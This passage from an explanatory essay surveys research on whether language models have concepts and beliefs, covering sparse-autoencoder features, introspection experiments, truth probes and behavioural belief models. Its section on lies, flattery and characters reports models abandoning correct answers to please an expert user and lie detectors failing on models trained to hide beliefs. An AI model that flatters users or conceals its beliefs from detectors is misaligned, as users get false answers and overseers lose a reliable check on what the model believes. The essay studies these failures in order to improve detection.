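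### Drawing inferences

To count as a concept, a state must contribute to reasoning as well as label its input. When the researchers raised the code error feature while the model read a correct program, the model predicted an error message. When they set the feature to a large negative value on the faulty program, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the mistake. With a slightly different prompt, it rewrote the program correctly.

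They also found a feature for addition. It was active on the names of a function that added two numbers and a second function that only called the first. It stayed off when the function multiplied instead. When the researchers forced the feature on for a function that multiplied 1 by 2, the model output 3 as the result, along with an explanation that the function returned the sum of its inputs. This is what one would expect if the model uses the feature to work out what a function does.

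In the researchers' longest chain of inference, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The correct answer is Sacramento, because Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers and Los Angeles is in California. The researchers switched off each active feature in turn and measured how much the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" fell. The five features that mattered most were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. When the model instead had to complete a sentence about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the features for Bryant and the Lakers still mattered, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect.

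This comparison makes it unlikely that the features were active only because the text was about a Californian athlete. Templeton and colleagues admit they picked a favourable example. For some other prompts, the method found no informative intermediate steps, possibly because the relevant computation happened in layers they did not study.

### Combining with other concepts

Under Evans's generality constraint, a model with the concepts CANBERRA, SYDNEY, CAPITAL and PORT must be able to think of either city as a capital or as a port. The "capital" feature in the Bryant example looks reusable in this way, because it is separate from the feature for California. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, provides more direct evidence. It traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese.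 Many of the features for smallness and for opposites were the same in all three languages, while other features selected the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", the model gave a word for "cold" in each language. It could therefore apply the same operation to a new item, even if the item came from a different language.

But swapping features one at a time does not fully test the constraint. A sparse autoencoder describes activations as a sum of features, and the order of the features in a sum makes no difference. The features for the two cities, capitals and ports could all be active for both "Canberra is a capital and Sydney is a port" and "Canberra is a port and Sydney is a capital". A thinker has to keep track of which city is the capital and which is the port. Attention gives an LLM the means to do this, but the features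 alone do not show how.

LLMs easily meet the constraint in their behaviour. A chatbot can write a limerick in which the Golden Gate Bridge is afraid of cats, and can explain why bridges can't be afraid of cats. A sceptic can still ask whether the model uses the same internal state when it writes the limerick, gives the bridge's length and plans a tourist's day. This matters because the constraint is supposed to explain why someone who can think one thought can think many others, and it couldn't explain that in a model with a separate mechanism for each thought.

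### Reporting an injected concept

Shea's definition ties concepts to deliberate thought, and people can often say what they are deliberating about. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can do something similar. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average for other words, and kept the difference as a vector for bread. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added the vector to the activations while the model read the question and answered.

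At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and correctly named the concept on about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, because otherwise it might have inferred the concept from its own answer. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's publicly released models reported one. The same vectors did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. A common failure was to deny the injection while writing about the concept, as when the model said it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm.

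Lindsey asked a yes-or-no question because a vector for "love" could make a model finish "I am thinking about" with "love" without any knowledge of its own state. To answer "yes", the model must in some way register that something has changed, but follow-up work suggests that it often registers only that. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the most favourable layers, the models reported an injection in 54% and 32% of their coherent answers, but they named the right concept in at most 14% and 13%. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". The models' wrong guesses did not resemble the injected concepts, as they should have if the models had partial access to the content.

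*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found the same separation in Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Detecting an injection and naming the concept relied on largely different mechanisms, with naming in later layers. Detection also depended on posttraining, since the base model reported injections about as often when there were none as when there was one. Smaller models may not detect injections at all. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that an injection made them more likely to say "yes" to any question, and that this fully accounted for their apparent successes. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) avoids this bias by asking where in the prompt the injection occurred. Three models chose the right position out of ten more often than the 10% expected from guessing.

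*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections but asks what this detection involves. A model might represent its own state as unusual, or it might only be sensitive to irregularities in its processing, which it then reports. The answer has limited bearing on whether models have concepts. A small child can have the concept DOG without being able to report thinking about dogs, so a model that fails the test may still have the concept. And a model that names the injected word may do so because the vector makes that word more likely, an effect steering experiments had already shown.

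### The case for conceptual understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that features such as the one for the bridge give LLMs a kind of conceptual understanding. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping connections. A reader may come across the bridge as "San Francisco's most famous landmark", as a name in Korean or as a photograph, and has to connect all of these to one thing. A feature that responds to all of them and affects what the model writes makes this connection for the model. They also describe how later layers can add what a feature implies, such as adding "mammal" to "cat", much as someone who has the concept BACHELOR can conclude that a bachelor is unmarried.

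They consider the objection that any system that predicts text well will contain states that correlate with things in the world without being about anything. They reply by applying the same conditions as in the Othello-GPT case. They think the steering experiments show that the model uses the feature, and that training gives the feature a function. They add that, according to some philosophers, a model can misapply a concept as long as other people can assess how it uses the term.

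Beckmann and Queloz claim only that the feature is functionally similar to a human concept, with the large qualification that LLMs contain a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel and differ greatly in quality. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and favours sports in general, including football. Another responds to the name and favours basketball. Their combined effect produces the answer, and sometimes a poor mechanism overrides a good one. They cite work on syllogisms in which researchers found a mechanism that handled logical form correctly, but the models were still less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were implausible.

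Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people take shortcuts too, but they think people differ from LLMs in their ability to override a shortcut and to look for a few principles that cover many cases. A good answer from an LLM is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than the same answer from a person, because the model has many ways of producing it without understanding.

### Whether features are the right units

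Beckmann and Queloz's case relies on features being real parts of the model, and there are reasons to doubt that sparse autoencoders divide a model up in the right way. The number of features depends partly on the size of the autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. Since the model was the same each time, we can't take the number of features as the number of concepts the model has in this area.

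Features also overlap. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features were for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks. The model's concept of the bridge might be the first of these features or several of them together.

An autoencoder can also miss things. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest autoencoder. Rare topics were most likely to be missing. Templeton and colleagues estimate that an autoencoder would need about a billion working features to have one dedicated to something mentioned once in a billion tokens. They also note that a model may pick out a thing without a dedicated feature. Features for "large non-capital city" and "in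 New York state" would together be enough to pick out New York City. Beckmann and Queloz list further criticisms, including that some features do not carry over to new data and others are statistical artefacts, though researchers have proposed remedies.

These problems affect some claims more than others. If adding a direction makes a model treat multiplication as addition, the direction has that effect however many other features the autoencoder finds. But a missing feature is poor evidence that the model lacks a concept, and a list of features is not an inventory of its concepts. To show that a model has no concept of something, researchers would need a nearly complete account of how it works, which they are far from having. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how one team changed its aims and adopted a more pragmatic approach, built around tasks that are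 relevant to the safety of current models and that researchers can use to check whether a method works.

### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

Some behavioural tests count against the idea that models have concepts, and their results do not depend on how researchers divide up the activations. When asked to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, GPT-4o correctly said that alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that did not rhyme and, when asked, agreed that it did not. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names such cases after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

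They argue that although there are countless ways to misunderstand a concept, people misunderstand it in only a few. A few well-chosen exam questions can therefore be enough to test a person's understanding, because correct answers rule out all the usual misunderstandings. They call such a set of questions a keystone. If an LLM can misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, it may pass the exam without understanding the concept.

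Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from three fields: literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), game theory (such as Pareto optimality) and psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they tested whether it could use the concept:

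| Task | Wrong answers, average | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether an example fits the concept | 28% | 24% | 33% |
| Writing an example that meets given conditions | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Editing an example so that it fits or stops fitting | 40% | 29% | 52% |

The paper reports the first row as an average "potemkin rate" of 0.55, which is the error rate doubled so that 1 corresponds to guessing. Nearly three quarters of these answers were therefore right, clearly better than chance but poor for anyone who has just defined the concept correctly.

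The researchers also asked models, in a separate query, whether examples the models had written fitted the concept. Inconsistency averaged 0.22 on the same doubled scale, but reached 0.64 for GPT-4o. In another test, models wrote new questions on a topic, answered them and then graded the answers. One model correctly worked out that two people whose parents were second cousins would be third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues treat such disagreements as a lower bound on misunderstanding. That seems too strong, because someone can know exactly what a third cousin is and still miscount generations.

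### Whether people do the same

Defenders of LLMs can reply that people also define things correctly and then misapply them. Many students can state what a Nash equilibrium is but fail to find one. Mancoridis and colleagues concede that a single correct definition may not be enough to show understanding, even in people. They also required some correct classifications before counting a concept as understood, but this improved the models' results on further questions only modestly. They did not test people on the same tasks. Instead, they give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make.

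This judgement is more convincing for rhyme than for psychological biases. To test the models on biases, the researchers had them classify posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and hired behavioural scientists to label the posts. Plenty of people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would disagree with the experts about such posts. It is much harder to imagine someone who can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme but offers a word that doesn't rhyme, then immediately sees that it doesn't. Even so, rhyme depends on sound and LLMs work with written tokens, so this failure may be one of performance rather than competence.

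Most of the models date from 2024 and the newest from early 2025, so the rates are probably out of date for the leading models of late 2026. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini were very consistent in judging their own examples, with scores of 0.04 and 0.03. But DeepSeek-R1 was no better than the other models at using concepts overall, and o3-mini did slightly worse than average when it graded its own answers to new questions. According to the January 2026 talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, current models still succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. The talk suggests that these patterns may draw attention to parts of what we mean by "concept" that earlier research on people and animals overlooked.

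On Shea's distinction, a definition is only one piece of the information that someone may store with a concept. A model that recites a definition may be repeating a sentence found in hundreds of textbooks. Beckmann and Queloz's mixture of mechanisms would explain why it then classifies examples badly, since one mechanism would produce the definition and others would handle the examples. Researchers could test this by looking for a feature that is active both when a model defines slant rhyme and when it correctly classifies a pair of words, then switching it off. If both abilities suffered, the model would be using one state for both. If only one did, "the model has the concept" would describe its definitions or its classifications, but not both.

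## Probes for truth, and beliefs as internal states

Beliefs, unlike concepts such as BRIDGE, are true or false. If LLMs have beliefs as internal states, their activations should differ between statements they take to be true and those they take to be false. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used a probe to look for this difference. They expected to find it because distinguishing true statements from false ones would help a model predict the text that follows. For example, a writer is likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" by calling it an old misconception, but may follow "The Earth orbits the sun" by discussing the other planets.

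Azaria and Mitchell (2023) compiled 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts, and fed them to a language model one at a time. They then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict from the activations at one layer whether each statement was true. They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about the test topic. At the best layers, the probe was right 71% of the time for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama-2-7B, both models from Meta. When they instead prompted OPT to label the statements itself, with a few labelled examples, it was right only about 54% of the time.

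Azaria and Mitchell point out that a model can write a sentence that its own activations mark as false, because it writes one token at a time and can't take any back. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings remain, and GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. A probe might catch this mistake at the end of the sentence. Despite the paper's title, "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying", the mistake isn't necessarily a lie, because the model may have had no state that marked the sentence as false until it finished writing it.

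### Consistency instead of labels

People can only label statements whose truth they know, and they sometimes get those wrong. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore used no labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true or both be false. For each yes-or-no question, they gave the model one text that answered "yes" and one that answered "no", and recorded the activations for both. They subtracted the average of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and did the same for the "no" texts, to remove the trace of the word itself. Then they trained a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no", while keeping this quantity as small as possible on average:

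(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term penalises a probe unless at least one of the probabilities is close to 0. Suppose a probe gives p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 for "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If both probabilities were 0.5, the total would be 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

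The probe was right 71.2% of the time on average over ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe evidently used information that the bad examples had not disturbed. The bad examples had little effect on most of the other models, so this result depends mainly on one model.

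Training pushes the probe towards extreme outputs however unsure the model may be, so these outputs are not the model's credences. The training loss is 0.16 for outputs of 0.6 and 0.4, even though they are perfectly consistent, but only 0.0001 for outputs of 0.99 and 0.01.

### Truth and what most people would say

Many properties besides truth belong to a statement and not to its negation. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives the example of being commonly believed. Suppose most people think that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A probe for truth might assign 0.1 to "Sydney is the capital" and 0.9 to its negation, while a probe for common belief might assign 0.9 and 0.1. Both pairs add up to 1 and have a loss of 0.01, so the method does not favor the probe for truth.

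The problem is quite general. For any statement *x* and any property *P* that it might have,

Pr(*x* and *P*(*x*)) + Pr(not *x*, or not *P*(*x*)) = 1

because the second claim is just the negation of the first. A probe for "true and commonly believed", or for "true and easy to check online", can therefore be as consistent as a probe for truth.

Labels help distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for popular opinion only if the data include statements about which most people are wrong. If most people are right about 990 of 1,000 test statements, a perfect probe for popular opinion will score 99%. Researchers can't easily add more statements that most people get wrong, since they need statements that nobody would dispute. They may even reward a probe for popular opinion by accident. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's data include the statement that humans have five senses, which most people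 would say is true but which is not clearly true.

For an LLM this alternative is quite plausible, for the same reason that the city coordinates might track how people write about places.

### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann also found a simpler failure, which involved negation. The original statements contained hardly any negations, so they wrote new ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They trained probes like Azaria and Mitchell's on LLaMA 30B, a larger model from Meta, and tested them on scientific facts and then on negated versions. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

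| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| Fourth from last | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Eighth from last | 81% | 37% | 60% |

For the last column, the training data included 550 negated statements about companies, as well as the original version of every negated fact in the test. The probes still did little better than chance. Scores as low as 37% suggest that they had partly learned to respond to familiar pairings, such as the earth orbiting the sun, regardless of the "not".

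Contrast-consistent search did no better on simple pairs of sentences, with an accuracy between 50% and 57%. The minimum is 50%, because the method doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true" and researchers count whichever scores better. The probes nevertheless satisfied the formula almost perfectly. At the last layer they gave an average of 0.97 to sentences without a negation and 0.04 to sentences with one, so they had learned to detect the word "not". Subtracting each group's average activation should have prevented this. These figures come from probes with a hidden layer, which can exploit subtler differences than the linear probes that Burns and colleagues used, but Levinstein and Herrmann report accuracy near chance for all the variants they tried.

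### Truth directions in later studies

Later research has partly explained why probes struggle with negation. *Truth is Universal* (2024) proposed that models have two relevant directions in their activations, one that tracks truth in every sentence and one that tracks it in reverse when the sentence is negated. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the balance between the two shifts from layer to layer. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B using sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". Probes from layers 4 to 10 of the model's 32 got almost every negated sentence backwards, but probes from the middle layers handled negation well. The choice of layer can't fully explain the earlier failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers, although their model was older and their probes more complicated.

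A successful probe might also merely pick up the wording of a sentence. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks this for experiments that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023 on Llama-2 models with 13 and 70 billion weights. Probes trained on plain and negated statements about cities were 96% and 99% accurate on negated statements about Spanish translations. A classifier given only the words scored 50%, so wording does not explain that success. The probes did much worse when trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one number is smaller. The probe for the smaller model was right 7% of the time, and the probe for the larger model was right 55% of the time, which is about the level of guessing.

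Truth directions also carry over between quite different topics. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that a probe trained on Llama 3.3 70B with any one of definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics worked well on the others. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which questions whether every model has a truth direction, found good transfer to negations and other logical variants but weaker transfer to harder question sets.

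A probe may fail on new statements because they are harder than the ones it was trained on. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. They scored each probe by how reliably it ranked true statements above false ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. On these lists of five cities, a probe trained on similar lists scored 0.82, but one trained on lists of two scored only 0.57. The activations contained some information about whether the longer claims were true, but the probe trained on easier claims did not detect it. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer these questions, and a model that can't count the German cities in a list may have no belief about whether the claim is true.

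### Lies, flattery and characters

Researchers hope to use truth probes to detect when a model says something it believes to be false. To test this, Ying and colleagues asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a biography of a user who had relevant expertise and preferred another answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth detected these lies barely better than guessing. A probe trained on every kind of statement and lie together did well, so the activations contained the relevant information.

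Counting every switch as a lie assumes that the model still believed its first answer when it switched. But a student who changes an answer after hearing from a professor may have changed their mind. If some of the models' switches were like this, a probe that detected no lie in those cases was right.

Role-play makes it even less clear what a probe should detect. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer as characters with false views, such as a conspiracy theorist. They then applied eight existing probes to 8,916 answers, and many of the probes did not reliably detect the falsehoods. Fiction raises a related problem. In Ying and colleagues' data, the same direction marks as true both that water boils at 100°C and that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. A person can agree with the statement about Frodo without believing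 that he existed. The direction may therefore track whether a statement is correct in its context rather than whether the model believes it about the world.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion weights. When prompts induced the models to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also tested the detectors on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, which their written reasoning revealed. The accuracy of every detector that relied on activations or token probabilities dropped sharply on these models. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

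### Four standards for a belief-like state

To judge whether a probe has found a belief, researchers need criteria for what counts as one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that an internal state is more belief-like the better it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

*Accuracy* requires that most of the statements a state marks as true are true, at least where the model ought to know the answer. If beliefs are to explain why LLMs are good at so many tasks, most of the relevant ones need to be true. The obvious objection is that a believer can have many false beliefs. A person who grew up with only invented history books would believe them, and developers could train a model on a false encyclopedia. Herrmann and Levinstein consider requiring instead that beliefs be reasonable given the evidence, but they think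 this is much harder to test. They propose starting with easy questions, just as someone trying to understand an unknown language would start with whether it is raining rather than with monetary policy. This is sensible advice for finding a belief-like state, but it doesn't make accuracy part of what belief is. Current probes do well on accuracy for simple facts.

*Coherence* requires that the state mark a statement and its negation as opposites, mark paraphrases alike, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". A state that marked "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false would be hard to describe as a belief about the cup and the dog, because nobody could say what the model's view was. People are inconsistent too, so a strict version of the standard would imply that they have no beliefs. Herrmann and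 Levinstein require only enough coherence, and they don't say how much is enough. Probes from the middle layers of newer models meet the requirement for negation and for pairs of facts joined by "and". The failure to transfer from "larger" to "smaller" is evidence against coherence in the older models.

*Uniformity* requires that one method of decoding work for every subject. Researchers need this most when they don't know the truth, because they can trust a probe there only if it reads the same state that it read for known facts. But it is unclear why a believer must meet this standard. A person's brain might store beliefs about faces and beliefs about numbers in unrelated ways, and the person would still hold both. Herrmann and Levinstein say that the standard is pragmatic and that what satisfies it depends on the available techniques. A better decoding method could therefore make a model's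 state count as more belief-like even though the model hadn't changed. That would be odd in an account of what a model believes, though acceptable in a guide to measurement. On the evidence so far, truth directions are uniform across several kinds of simple statement but not across counting, longer arithmetic and sycophantic answers.

*Use* requires that the state influence what the model writes in the way a belief would. Levinstein and Herrmann explain why this is needed with the example of an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Someone could make good forecasts by reversing his tips, but the uncle neither believes those forecasts nor invests by them. A probe can likewise extract accurate predictions that play no part in the model's processing. To test for use, researchers could shift the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and ask the model what to take out in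 the rain. A model that used the state might recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella.

Such results are hard to interpret without knowing the model's goals. A model that aims to inform and a model that aims to deceive would both benefit from true beliefs, but they would write very different things. An intervention that changed nothing, or had an unexpected effect, might therefore be evidence about the model's goals rather than its beliefs.

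Current evidence is weakest on this standard. Marks and Tegmark altered supposed truth directions to see whether a model would change its answer when asked if a statement was true or false. This tests the model's verdicts on statements, but not whether it relies on the same state when giving advice or making plans. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked a model to rate how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence. Probes could predict the ratings from activations recorded while the model read only the story, and changing those activations shifted the ratings. However, they use "belief" to mean a probability distribution over such features, and giving a rating is only a small part of what a belief is supposed to do.

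Ying and colleagues found that pushing an 8-billion-weight model's activations along directions specific to one kind of truth usually made it favour correct answers to factual questions more, but pushing along the direction that worked for every kind made it favour them less. They suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, which a probe can read but the model does not use. If so, the direction that best meets the criterion of uniformity is also the one that least meets the criterion of use. However, both effects were small, and the general direction had also been fitted to sycophantic answers, which may have made it a poor indicator of plain factual truth.

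### Which concepts are active and what the model believes

Finding which concepts are active in a model does not show what it believes. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives the example of the concepts KILL and HUMANS. If both are active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Identifying a whole proposition does not show what the model believes either, because the model could believe that there has been an earthquake, want to bring it about, or suppose it for the sake of argument. Chalmers therefore calls for *propositional interpretability*, which would explain an AI system in terms of its attitudes to propositions.

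The long-term goal is what Chalmers calls *thought logging*, in which a second system would use the computational facts about a model, and perhaps facts about its surroundings, to list the model's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move would win, the resulting goal of making that move, and the move itself. A fuller log would add the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism that produced it. No log could include every attitude, since someone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes infinitely many things that follow from it, such as that it is raining or snowing. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only active judgements or the most important attitudes.

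Existing methods each provide part of this. Probes can decode whole propositions, but usually only ones that researchers have chosen beforehand and know to be true or false. Probes are also much better suited to beliefs than to goals. Sparse autoencoders can find things nobody was looking for, but these are mostly concepts rather than whole propositions, and some of the features don't represent concepts either. For instance, a feature for sycophancy may be active when the model flatters someone, even if the model is not representing flattery. The intermediate steps that reasoning models write out already consist of propositions, but they leave a lot out and are often inaccurate about why the model gave its answer.

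Chalmers sees some promise in a 2024 method by Feng and colleagues. One probe finds names in the activations, such as "Greg", another finds countries, such as "Italy", and a third identifies which name the model has linked to which country. Together they produce a proposition, such as that Greg lives in Italy. This addresses a problem with listing active features. If the list contains two cities and the features CAPITAL and PORT, it doesn't show which city is the capital. However, the method covers only a few types of proposition and doesn't distinguish believing that Greg lives in Italy from supposing it.

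A more basic obstacle is that nobody has a complete theory of what gives an internal state its content. Most theories appeal to information, use, or both. Chalmers thinks information works better for perception and use works better for abstract concepts such as democracy. On externalist theories, content also depends on a system's surroundings, so even a perfect record of a model's computations might not determine what its states are about. A log could include facts about the surroundings, or use only descriptions that don't depend on them, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

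Some philosophers would reject the project because they think AI systems have no minds and therefore no beliefs. Chalmers replies that researchers can study *generalised propositional attitudes*, which are defined by their role in explaining behaviour and do not require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat has representations and goals. Their contents need not resemble sentences, so an animal's internal map of its surroundings would count. Chalmers also thinks there are several notions of belief, and that disputes over which is the real one are partly about words.

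This lets research go ahead without settling whether models have minds. It doesn't make probe results easier to interpret, because a state that tracks what most people would say differs from a generalised belief as much as from an ordinary one.

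## One estimate behind sixteen answers, and beliefs as patterns in behaviour

Researchers who train truth probes look for beliefs inside a model, while Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for them in models' behaviour. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 40% chance of kidney disease will say so when asked, order a cheap test and hold off on a risky operation, and that one estimate explains all three actions. Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number could likewise explain an LLM's answers to many different questions about the same case.

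### Sixteen questions about one patient

They used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the medical domain, each case is a patient's profile from a US health survey, with details such as age, weight and smoking, and the unknown fact is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second domain, each case is part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown fact is whether a particular player is one. In the third, each case describes a social science experiment, and the unknown fact is whether the average result was higher in one condition than in the other.

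Each case came with 16 questions, and each prompt repeated the details of the case and asked for reasoning before the answer. These are the questions about kidney disease:

| Kind of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the disease? | 3 | Give a number from 0 to 1 |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should this patient be screened? |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 33.3% |
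| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient |
| Bet | 4 | Win 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |

The three examples, one with a threshold, one with costs and one with a bet, are the same problem in different words. Someone who thinks the probability of disease is *z* expects to gain 2*z* − (1 − *z*) points from the bet, which is positive when *z* is above 1/3. The other versions used thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%, with matching costs and bets.

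Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model that gives each case a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the LLM's degree of belief that the patient has the disease. They used most of the cases to estimate how *z* relates to each of the 16 answers. For the remaining cases, they inferred *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred *z* from the 13 decisions and used it to predict the three answers about likelihood.

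One number can "predict" any set of answers if the rules for reading it are loose enough. For example, the digits after the decimal point in 0.1011 could encode an LLM's answers to four questions as yes, no, yes, yes. Smolin and Wilder therefore required that a higher *z* always make the LLM more likely to screen the patient or take the bet, because a stronger belief in the disease should have that effect.

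### From an estimate to a choice

For decisions with a threshold, costs or a bet, one version of their statistical model uses the formula

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here a = 1 means the LLM acts, by screening the patient or taking the bet, and τ is the threshold the instructions imply. Logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. β measures how sharply the LLM's choices depend on whether *z* is above the threshold, and α measures any general tendency to act or not to act.

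Suppose α = 0, β = 3 and *z* = 0.4. With a threshold of 1/3, the right-hand side is 3 × (−0.405 + 0.693), or about 0.86, which gives a probability of acting of about 0.70. With a threshold of 1/5, it is 3 × (−0.405 + 1.386), or about 2.94, and the probability rises to about 0.95. An LLM that followed its instructions perfectly would act every time in both cases. The formula allows for occasional lapses, which are more common when the estimate is close to the threshold.

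### How well one number predicts

For the most capable of the nine LLMs, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. R² was between 0.6 and 0.9. Predictability broadly rose with general ability, and weaker LLMs were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference. If an LLM had used one estimate for medical advice and an unrelated one for bets, the second number should have helped.

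An observer who has seen an LLM take bets may have learned its betting habits, so Smolin and Wilder also predicted answers to kinds of question that the statistical model had not been fitted to. They fitted α and β to two of the three wordings and predicted choices in the third. They did the same with domains, and then changed wording and domain at once. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable LLMs, with an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, but got considerably worse for weaker ones.

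Weaker LLMs also showed framing effects, often needing a higher *z* to take a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. Suppose such an LLM, with β = 3 and *z* = 0.4, treats the 2-point bet as if it required a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3. It will take the bet only about 23% of the time, although it follows the equivalent threshold instruction 70% of the time. These effects had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model and the strongest of the three whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plot. Smolin and Wilder don't call the effects irrational, since someone who dislikes risk might also demand better odds before betting. They suggest that weaker LLMs have degrees of belief that don't work quite like probabilities.

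The simplest way to measure *z*, asking the LLM for a probability as a number, worked well. For the best LLMs, this single answer achieved over 90% of the predictive success of all the answers together.

### Branching the reasoning

An LLM that reasons before it answers may reach different conclusions on different runs. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had two LLMs, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, each write five passages of reasoning about each case. They then asked for a probability five times per passage, starting from the end of the passage each time. Across 30 cases per domain, about half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the passages.

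They then asked all 16 questions after each of 20 passages per case. Answers usually predicted each other better when they followed the same passage, but answers after different passages still had some predictive value. An LLM's estimate for a patient therefore comes partly from its training and partly from the reasoning it happens to write. People also change their minds while deliberating, but an LLM can have several versions of the same deliberation at once, so it is unclear whether the model or each separate conversation holds the belief.

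### Betting against a stated probability

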